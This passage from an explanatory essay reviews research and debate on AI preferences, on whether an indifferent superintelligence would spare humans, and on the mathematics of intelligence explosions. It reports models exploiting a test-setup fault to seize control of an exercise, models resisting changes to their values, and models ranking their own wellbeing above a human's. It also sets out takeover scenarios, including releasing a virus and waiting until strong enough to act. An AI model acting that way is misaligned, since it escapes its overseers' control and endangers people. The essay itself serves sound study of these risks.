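In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with no people, for 30 hours each. Each island had some blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents built towers, tested the island's physics, laid out constellations and went bowling. One accidentally threw its ring into the sea and built a heart in memory of it. A file in each agent's workspace had described it as curious and easily bored, so the exploring is not very surprising. The agents filled their free time with human games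 and symbols, which shows how much they had taken from people. Because no people were present, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have preferred company.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models as agents with simulated files from a city budget, a hospital, a college and a waterway monitoring programme. The files contained problems that mattered to people and that an agent could find and help to solve, such as overdue reviews and unfair allocations. In 1,800 runs with open-ended instructions, such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records 96.9% of the time but produced a document or set themselves a task only 18.7% of the time. When asked to summarise the files instead, they produced something in 86.0% of runs.

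In 72% of the open-ended runs by nine of the models, the agent mentioned at least one of the problems, but it worked on one in only 4.3%. Some agents may have been waiting for instructions rather than showing indifference. In 32.4% of all the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, and the software gave it no way to ask for one. An agent that waits for instructions is, if anything, too dependent on people. Most of the models were also small or old. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer one, worked on a problem in 87% of its runs when asked to look at the files and see what needed doing, although in 35% of them it wrote something that contradicted the records.

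### What models choose

Another approach is to ask models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then looked for a set of scores that would account for the choices. Each outcome x has an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the model should prefer x to y with probability

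P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If they differ by as much as the square root in the formula, it should choose the higher one 84% of the time.

Such scores fitted larger models better than smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in under 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. Larger models also had preferences more similar to one another's, which Mazeika and colleagues attributed to overlapping training data.

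Some of the preferences were alarming. The researchers modeled the value of N lives as a ln N + b, fitting a and b separately for each country. From these curves they calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

These values are bad, but an indifferent AI would not have them. GPT-4o's choices depended on how many people would live and on who they were. If an AI gave no weight to people, *a* would be zero for every country, and the AI would have no preference between saving one life and saving a thousand.

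Two later studies cast doubt on how much such choices reveal. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models and varied the task the model was doing when it chose, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of preferences held, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. If GPT-4o's rate of ten to one changed by that much, it could become four to one or 25 to one.

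In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Entries written for outcomes the model had ranked high beat those written for outcomes it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Simply urging the model to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

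The models did respond when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries beat entries with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. So deliberate training seems to have affected the models' work, while the preferences that the questionnaires uncovered did not.

### From these models to a superintelligence

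None of this measures the priorities of a superintelligence, because the models are much less capable and their freedom came from people. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that an agent that picks its own goals always does so within limits set by its software and instructions, even when the instructions are vague. On the island, a program prompted each agent to continue whenever it stopped. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes that no truly free AI agents exist yet, because people control all AI systems and design them for human purposes.

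The agents also had nothing to gain by ignoring anyone. To learn whether an AI would ignore people, researchers would have to observe it when it was strongly motivated to pursue another goal, could achieve that goal without them, and did not think it was being tested. A superintelligence might be in that position for most of its existence. Researchers can try to recreate these conditions, but the better an AI is at recognising tests, the less they can learn from its behaviour in one.

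Comparisons between smaller and larger models are the closest thing to evidence about more capable AI. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had more coherent preferences, were more opposed to gaining power by coercion, and were less willing to have their values changed. If these trends continued, a superintelligence would hold firmly to values in which people mattered, though some far more than others. But the models date from early 2025, so extending the trends to a superintelligence is a long extrapolation. The trends are also in answers to questionnaires, and Zhou and Ackerman found that their models' answers had no measurable effect on how well the models did their work.

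## Whether an AI that ignores people would leave them alive

Even if a superintelligence were indifferent to people and nobody could stop it from doing what it liked with the solar system, it might leave them alone. People are indifferent to most living things, and a great many of those survive.

### The hope of being left alone

In *Singularity and the anthropocentric bias*, Svedic makes the hopeful argument that machines and people might have little to fight about. Groups fight when they want the same scarce thing and it is worth fighting over. Machines may prefer cold, vacuum and sunlight to the human habitat we tend to assume they would want. The solar system has plenty of all three away from the Earth.

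Space does have some advantages for machines. Oxygen and water corrode them on Earth, and a solar panel in the right orbit gets constant sunlight, with no night or clouds. But a vacuum insulates, so computers in space need large radiators to get rid of their heat. The bigger problem is that an AI would start on Earth, where all the mines, factories and power stations are. Even if it meant to move to space, it would probably have to build a lot on the ground first.

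People often compare a superintelligence's possible indifference to humans with our indifference to ants. Builders destroy ant nests when they put up houses, but ants are still everywhere, because killing them all would be a lot of work for no benefit. If a superintelligence treated us the same way, it might flatten some towns without putting humanity in much danger.

However, ants need many of the same things we do, such as breathable air, a mild climate and soil that plants can grow in. When we protect these for ourselves, we also protect them for ants, but machines don't need any of them.

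We also have little use for the material in an ant. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) that people haven't taken cows apart for spare parts largely because we can't yet turn the parts into anything more useful than a cow. The number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and those that remain are here because some people like having them around.

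### Why nearly any goal calls for resources

Soares assumes that the AI wants more than it already has. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AIs with almost any goal would, and Bostrom later named the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals will tend to share many intermediate ones, because some things help with nearly any goal, such as energy, matter, computing power and staying in existence.

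Bostrom's sand-counting AI has no interest in power stations for their own sake, but it can never be perfectly certain that it has counted correctly. It could use more computers to check the count again, and better defences to stop anyone from disturbing the beach. Each addition makes success very slightly more likely, and since the AI has no other goal, it has no reason to stop adding more.

A less demanding AI might stop early. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky considers an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. He points out that its developer would call that a failure and build another AI. Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and he thinks easygoing minds don't solve problems of that kind.

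His example is a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its model o1 in 2024. The program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a fault in the test setup gave it control over the software running the exercise. It then started a new copy of the target with an added command to print the answer. Training on hard problems had apparently made the model persistent. But persisting at a task is different from seeking unlimited resources, and o1 took only what it needed to finish. Szeider's idle agents didn't ask for greater abilities either.

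Yudkowsky has a better argument that an AI would keep wanting more energy. Training would probably give it many goals, and if even one of them could never be fully met, the AI could always do a little better with a little more energy. He adds that an AI that preferred to exert little effort might find it easiest to build a hard-working AI to serve it.

### What the Earth's sunlight is worth

An AI trying to collect as much energy as possible might build a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around a star such as the Sun. To spare the Earth, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach us.

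It is easy to work out how much this would cost. By the time sunlight reaches the Earth's distance d from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 parts in ten billion.

People who expect an AI to leave us alone find this number reassuring, because the gift would be so small. Yudkowsky reads it the other way. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Arnault's wealth doesn't lead him to spend $77 on any particular thing that he has no wish to buy. He certainly could, but only if he wanted to, and the wanting does nearly all the work. An indifferent AI would likewise be slightly worse off for leaving the gap and would get nothing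 in return. (People might hope to pay for their sunlight, but that depends on their having something to sell.)

Both readings are correct. The number shows that sparing us would be very cheap, and it can't show that anyone would bother.

An AI that did care about people could keep them alive with much less sunlight than the Earth now receives. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but even if only a thousandth of the energy ended up in people, they would need only about a two-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth now.

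A gap in the shell would not keep people alive if the AI wanted the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of us, and that an AI could use this mass as energy to run computers. If it took the Sun apart, it would have to supply people with light or food some other way.

### Taking both

Soares argues that an indifferent AI could take energy from both the Sun and the Earth, so the Sun's far greater supply would not be a reason for it to leave us alone. The AI would extract energy from the Earth's living things if doing so yielded more energy than it used.

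He recalled, without checking, that burning the living things on a square metre releases about ten times as much energy as that area gets from sunlight in a day. If that is right, burning all life on Earth would release as much energy as the planet gets from the sun in ten days. A complete Dyson sphere would collect that much in about 0.4 milliseconds. The gain is tiny, but an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to forgo it.

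Nor does the AI have to touch anyone. If it surrounds the Sun and leaves no gap, the Earth freezes.

Soares gives another reason, unrelated to energy, why such an AI might kill people. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could be a serious rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building it.

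He is less convincing here. Paul Christiano, replying to the post, argued that a very powerful AI could make people almost harmless for much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested posting several superintelligent guards for each person, which would take little energy compared with what the person's body uses. The danger from people matters much more to an AI that is only slightly more capable than they are, because it can't be sure of winning. Such an AI might release an engineered virus as soon as it had enough robots to manage without human workers. But a failed attack would alert everyone, so an AI that was steadily gaining power might do better to wait.

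Soares still thinks the resource argument is enough by itself. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

Some of his critics accept this. Ryan Greenblatt disputes MIRI's view that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. But he agrees, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), that everyone would die if the AIs in power had no motive at all to keep people alive. He and MIRI disagree mostly about whether the AIs would have such a motive.

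### How little concern might be enough

Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He complained that Soares had not asked how much the AI would gain by killing them, which Christiano guessed was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

Most of this comes from speed. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach, so an AI that sets off later will reach fewer of them. If the supply ran out steadily over ten billion years, to take a round number, a year's delay would lose one part in ten billion, and a month's delay about one part in 120 billion. Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth fit for people would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. If progress were very rapid, as MIRI pictures it, he thought the delay would be only hours or days.

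If sparing people takes so few resources, even very slight concern for them could be enough reason for an AI to do it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on minor concerns, such as protecting wildlife and showing respect to gods they don't believe in. Christiano saw no reason to be confident that an AI would lack even this much concern for the civilization that made it, since preferences seem to form in messy ways. Training on human writing makes a little concern more likely.

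An AI like this would fit the first claim about superintelligence very well. It could devote 99.9999999% of its resources to other things, never speak to anyone, and still leave people alive.

Christiano did not find this very comforting, because he saw other ways people could die. AIs at war with one another might seize everything within reach in order to win. A weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats. Or an AI might have a preference incompatible with our survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than people being killed by an AI that was merely indifferent to them.

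Soares answered that his post was only about AIs with no concern for people at all. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values in general.

### Caring in the wrong way

Soares and Yudkowsky develop this answer in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, one of the supplement's central points is that people are hardly ever the most efficient solution to a problem, so they would survive only if an AI wanted people in particular.

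*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* supposes that an AI does want "free people getting what they want", and will spend a billionth of the universe on it. It then lists ways this could go wrong. The AI might grant every wish, so that humanity dies the first time someone wishes for its destruction. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals.

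An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might also have other preferences that lead it to change us in ways we would hate. Similarly, many people who want to preserve nature would gladly remove its parasites.

These examples show that a little concern doesn't guarantee a good life, but people survive in several of them, at least for a while. The authors would regard that as a poor result, and they are right that it would be a terrible waste of a universe. Still, an AI that kept people in a small, badly run world would not have killed them. Christiano also answered the worry about unwelcome help by saying that anyone who wants to help a creature can usually see when it objects and try something else. This seems right for creatures that can talk, if the AI cares about what they want and not just about having something like them around.

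A reader of the *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised a more basic problem. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a universe with people in it, all else being equal, and still choose something else every time. A billionth of the resources within its reach might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If the AI would rather have that galaxy than the people, having a billion others won't change its choice.

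Another reader estimated how much computing people would displace. If a person needs 8,000 kilograms of matter to live in minimal comfort, the best possible computer of that mass might do about 10³⁹ operations in a second. All of today's computers together would need some three billion years to do as many.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, one that makes an AI willing to give up a small fraction of what it has, however much that is. He thinks people have this kind of concern. Even those who try to maximise the total good in the world probably wouldn't kill everyone on a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. An AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would lack this concern, because it wouldn't see the people already alive as having any special claim on the atoms they were using.

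This disagreement matters more than exactly how much the AI cares about people. If the AI respects existing creatures, a billionth of its concern may be enough to keep people alive. But if it just ranks possible uses for each piece of matter, people survive only if keeping them alive ranks first for some of it, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

### Estimates of the death toll

Greenblatt used these considerations to forecast what would happen if misaligned AIs took over. He expected about half of all people to die and put the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He called his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, but he showed where the numbers came from.

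He first estimated an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about people, or, even if they don't, someone else might reward them for sparing people. For example, they might expect to meet aliens who would trade something for living humans. They might also engage in *acausal trade*, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants, because each can predict how the other would respond. Soares allows that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens, but has called one theory of cooperation without contact "mumbojumbo".

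Greenblatt thought there was an 85% chance that an AI would have a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough. The motive would therefore exist and succeed about 70% of the time (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). After adjusting for the chance of stronger concern, he put the risk that industrial expansion would kill a large fraction of people at 25%, and the risk that it would kill everyone at 15%. He added a 4% risk of extinction because an AI might actively want people dead or changed beyond recognition, and about 5% from the takeover itself, for a total extinction risk of roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die, which adds about 26% and brings the expected toll to about half of all people.

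The result depends heavily on the initial guesses. One reader accepted the structure of the argument but couldn't put the chance of even slight concern above 10 or 15%. Greenblatt himself became somewhat less optimistic in the later discussion. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on us, and he relied more on payments from others. He also raised his estimate of the chance that expansion would kill more than half of all people to perhaps 35%.

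Levin's figures in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* imply that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, but he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back if machines were boiling the oceans, and that they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to kill them all.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than any of them. If anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, they write in their book, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". In his Lawfare review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) finds this confidence premature. Among other things, he doubts that a misaligned AI would necessarily win, since by then it might face billions of other capable AIs as well as billions of people. This is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would succeed,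 but it gives little reason to think people would survive one that did. And Christiano most feared a war over resources in a world with many competing AIs.

### The price of waiting

A month's delay costs almost nothing only if the AI is patient and has no rivals.

Suppose that an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, which is quite patient by human standards. A month's delay would then lose it about one part in 1,200 of the value of its resources. If it cared about people only enough to give up a billionth of its resources for them, that loss would be roughly 800,000 times too large, and it would not wait even an hour. Greenblatt accepts that impatience would outweigh small amounts of concern, but notes that an impatient AI would also have less reason to seize power in the first place and more reason to accept a deal from people.

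An AI with rivals could lose even more by waiting. If its industry doubles in size every D weeks and it pauses for T weeks, a rival of equal size that doesn't pause ends up 2^(T/D) times as large. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build and that could double in a matter of weeks. With a doubling time of two weeks, a four-week pause would leave the rival four times as large. The AIs could avoid this by all agreeing to pause, but they would have to trust one another, and at least some of them would have to want people to live.

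Growth at this rate would also make the Earth dangerous long before anyone built a Dyson sphere. Christiano thought that climate damage from rapid industrialization was a much more important threat than the loss of the Sun. Human civilization uses about 20 trillion watts. Nine doublings, at two weeks each, would raise this to about 10,000 trillion watts in 18 weeks. If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat would equal about a twelfth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by more than five degrees Celsius. Four more doublings would raise the waste heat above the absorbed sunlight.

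An AI could prevent this by moving its heavy industry into space sooner, or by keeping people in shelters while it ruined the surface. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would take more resources than sheltering people on it, but still probably less than a billionth of what the AI would have in the long run. He and Christiano may be right that the delay would be about a month or less, but nobody has good evidence for it. Epoch AI found that hardly anyone has worked out how long AIs would take to build particular technologies such as Dyson spheres.

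The length of the delay could determine whether an AI with slight concern for people leaves them alive. It makes no difference if the AI has no concern for people and expects nothing in return for sparing them, because then it would not wait at all.

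## Why self-feeding growth is concentrated at the end

The second claim, that a superintelligence would arrive late and suddenly, starts from feedback, in which better AI helps to build better AI. Whether this feedback ends in a rush depends on how much faster progress becomes as AI improves. Savings also grow through feedback, because interest earns interest, but predictably enough that people plan their retirements around it.

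### The growth exponent

Economists often model this kind of feedback with the equation

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the level reached so far, dA/dt is the speed at which it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how much a higher level adds to the speed. If p is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If p is between 0 and 1, A rises faster than that but more slowly than an exponential. If p is 1, it rises by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. Above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and the growth is hyperbolic.

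Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 1 every doubling takes the same time, while at p = 2 each takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 50 years, the next takes 25, then 12.5, and the total never passes 100 years. Hyperbolic growth therefore has a final date, even if p is only slightly above 1, though the date is then further off. At p = 1.1, all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first.

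If p is 2, k is 1/100 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 100/(100 − t), with t in years. The table compares it with an exponential that also rises a thousandfold in 99.9 years.

| Level | Hyperbola gets there in | Exponential gets there in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 90 | year 33.3 |
| 100 | year 99 | year 66.6 |
| 1,000 | year 99.9 | year 99.9 |
| 10,000 | year 99.99 | year 133.2 |

The hyperbola's first tenfold rise takes 90 years, its second takes nine years, and its third takes under 11 months. The exponential takes about 33 years for each. In year 90 the exponential has passed 500 and the hyperbola has only reached 10, so the hyperbola looks much slower. At that point it is growing at 10% a year. If it stayed at that rate, it would reach about 27 by year 99.9, instead of 1,000.

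In absolute amounts, the growth of both curves is concentrated at the end, since each gains 900 of its 999 points during the last tenfold rise. But the exponential doubles every ten years throughout, so its proportional growth is steady and that last rise takes a third of a century. The hyperbola's proportional growth is concentrated at the end too, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

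### Why an exponential has no bend

On ordinary axes, an exponential seems to go vertical near the right-hand edge of the chart, wherever that edge is. If you plot another ten years, the part that looked vertical now looks flat, and the curve seems to go vertical at the new edge instead. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium about the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts, the writer Kevin Kelly used this to object to how people often point to the place where an exponential "takes off". He suggested that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn such a chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

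Theodore Modis makes the same point about the "knee" of the curve in a passage quoted by Reconcilosophy (2018). He draws one exponential four times with different vertical scales, and the apparent knee moves from time 70 to time 7.

Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he never meant the singularity as a point where growth becomes infinite. He used the word loosely, for a horizon that is hard to see past. But an exponential curve gives no reason to put that horizon at one date rather than another.

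Kelly's objection doesn't work against a hyperbola. In the example above, year 100 is the final date no matter where you stop plotting or how you stretch the axes. You can tell the two kinds of curve apart by plotting how long each doubling takes. The line is flat for an exponential and falls steadily to zero at year 100 for the hyperbola in the example.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

Solomonoff applied this idea to AI. In the philosopher Toby Ord's simplified version, from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, computers double in speed every two years. Then AIs take over improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AIs work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes only one year. The one after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years.

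The original calculation, by Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, is less tidy. He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every four years if only the existing human computer scientists worked on it, and that a larger research community would speed this up in proportion. A fixed yearly budget R then pays for more and more artificial researchers. If c is the size of the whole community, with the human one counted as 1, his equations combine into

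dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

The c² makes this behave like the growth equation with p = 2 once c is large. When R = 1, one year's budget could buy the equivalent of the entire human community at the starting price. With that budget, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of it, c takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

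In the middle case, the community takes more than five years to double. It reaches ten times its original size a little over a year before the end, and a hundred times about six weeks before.

Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. But he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. He considered it a critical assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies, such as the transistor and then the integrated circuit.

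### Faster than any exponential, with no final date

How much of this depends on the particular equation? Ord replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A), so that dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for each small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed, so the time to climb from a starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, and growth never stalls on the way up, there is a singularity at t*. Ord calls this the *blow-up condition*. In the worked example, f(A) is A²/100 and the integral is exactly 100 years, whereas for an exponential it is infinite.

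Some functions lie between the two. If f(A) = A log A, growth eventually becomes faster than any exponential, but the integral is still infinite, so there is no final date. The number of digits in A doubles at regular intervals, from three to six to twelve and so on indefinitely. Ord suggests that this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grew in proportion to log A because there were more researchers to learn from. Kurzweil preferred this curve to a hyperbola because he found it hard to see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

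The range in between is narrow with this kind of equation. Squaring the logarithm, which gives A(log A)², is enough to bring back a final date. Allowing for the time each round of improvement takes makes the range much wider.

### Generation time

An AI can help design a better AI, but somebody has to build and train the new system before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to audio feedback when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The howl grows in steps about a tenth of a second long, because the sound takes that long to travel back to the microphone. These steps are too short to notice, but in AI a step could last months or years. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*.

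If every round takes a year, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements are. Ten years contain only ten rounds, and each one ends at a finite level. To reach infinity by a fixed date, an AI would have to complete infinitely many rounds before then. Ord's singularity theorem makes this exact. Let the nth round take a time Tₙ and raise A by ΔAₙ. There is a singularity if and only if both of these are true:

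1. T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
2. ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other. Suppose the rounds take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The first thousand rounds take about 7.5 years and the first million about 14.4. Even if each round multiplied A by 2^A, there would be no singularity. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is slightly shorter, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

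Solomonoff's toy series passes both tests, because its generation times add up to four years and speed doubles every time, but it assumes that the times can keep halving. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that they could get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a replacement for the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and developing better methods for training a model takes months. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but this is a small part of what makes AI better, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

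### How an explosion would probably unfold

If generation times can fall a long way but not to zero, Ord finds it plausible that progress would begin as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AIs did more of the work, generations would get shorter and growth would speed up. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then flatten out as it neared some ceiling. That ceiling might come from physics, the type of chip, a lack of training data, or flaws in the AI that started the process, so it could be well below the highest intelligence possible in principle.

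For example, suppose that each round doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If this could go on forever, infinitely many rounds would fit into ten years. Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The rounds reach this minimum after about 9.2 years and 24 doublings, and from then on A doubles every month. There is no singularity, but A still rises 64-fold in the first five years and more than a hundred-million-fold in the next five.

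So the argument for a late surprise depends on the growth rate rising for long enough before something caps it, not on a singularity. Even if the growth rate didn't keep rising, AI could speed up progress enough to be dangerous. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would bring a decade of progress every year.

### What measurements can show

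Measuring how AI progress depends on the level reached can wrongly suggest that an explosion is coming. Suppose that a measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude that p is above 1 and that A must therefore become infinite by some final date. But if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

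The blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity. If an AI's progress followed A² until A reached a million and was merely proportional to A after that, every measurement below a million would fit a hyperbola perfectly, yet the singularity would never come. Returns could also be poor now and much stronger later. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, unless there is already good reason to assume a particular form for f(A).

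He still counts strong returns as some evidence for an explosion, and thinks governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because hardly anyone needs to know what happens at infinity. A government would want to know whether the next thousandfold improvement will take ten years or one, and measurements close to the present level help answer that.

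### The population that was due to become infinite

The best-known hyperbola in history describes world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best fit was the growth equation with p close to 2. On that curve, world population became infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. That day passed three weeks ago, with about eight billion people alive. Time reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't really believe his own prediction.

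Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the curve with two assumptions. The first is that technology limits how many people the land can feed. The second is that more people have more ideas, and everyone can use a good idea. If each person adds about the same percentage to technology, the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, so p = 2. Kremer found that this fitted most of history since a million years BC. He also found that, among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster growth in both technology and population.

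In Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander describes how the pattern ended. For thousands of years, the world economy's doubling time had been falling, on a trend that would have reached zero around the early 21st century. It stopped falling around 1960, partly because people can't reproduce arbitrarily fast. From about 1650, English technology seems to have improved faster than the population could grow, so people became richer instead of only more numerous. Later, families chose to have fewer children than they could afford. Machines replaced some of the missing workers, but Alexander notes that tractors can't invent things. The loop broke because more wealth no longer automatically produced more inventors.

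This fits Ord's theorem well. A human generation takes at least about two decades, so population growth could never have reached a true singularity, however much each generation improved on the last.

It is less clear when population left the curve. Slate Star Codex gives 1960 as the last year in which the equation held. But in 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes that the population was still ahead in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* puts the departure at around 2000. The dates differ because some are based on the growth rate and others on the total population. The growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, but the population was above the curve at the time, and the curve took about three decades to catch up. Anyone who looked only at the total would have thought the hyperbola was intact long after the feedback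 behind it had failed.

The history supports only rough conclusions. Alexander calls parts of his account very speculative, and says it relies on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. Still, the history suggests that this kind of growth can continue for a very long time, and that it can also stop well before the curve is close to vertical.

Alexander thinks AI could restore the feedback loop. If money can buy AI researchers, then more wealth produces more research again, as it did when wealth meant more food and more people. This works only if spending more keeps producing more research. In a reply to a reader, he doubted that AI tools for human researchers would be enough, because one AI might double a scientist's output but a second wouldn't necessarily triple it.

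### Does research get harder too quickly?

François Chollet thinks a self-improving AI would soon stagnate. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observes that the number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century, and that computing power also grew exponentially. Yet physics didn't advance many times further between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous 50 years, and may even have advanced slightly less. If exponentially growing inputs have produced only steady progress, then discoveries must be getting harder about as fast as the number of scientists grows.

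To illustrate this, Chollet simulated a new field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one at a time, and each chose the most valuable set of discoveries that would fit in a single career. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then supposed that an AI's discoveries shrink in value by a constant factor each time. What the AI learns makes it faster, but the total it can learn is limited, so its progress eventually falls towards zero.

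The conclusion follows from the assumption. If each discovery is worth, say, half as much as the one before, all the discoveries together are worth only twice the first, and the AI fails Ord's second condition however fast it works. Chollet's simulation doesn't support the assumption very well. The second researcher achieved 39% of what the first did, but the third achieved 79% of what the second did. If the ratio had stayed at 39%, the third would have scored about 120 instead of 246. The simulation also gives the field a fixed stock of discoveries. Chollet argues that new fields open up too slowly to change the result, but he says he has no data for the random numbers he used and tells readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

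He also accepts that progress could be exponential at first if the stock of big discoveries is large enough. That concedes a lot, because an early exponential stretch might be enough to get past human ability. His historical point, which is stronger, implies that adding AI researchers could speed up AI progress by much less than the increase in their number. Whether that speedup would be enough depends on how quickly AI research in particular is getting harder.

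Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. There is no agreed unit for how much physics people know, and the same record can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another.

### The argument over S-curves

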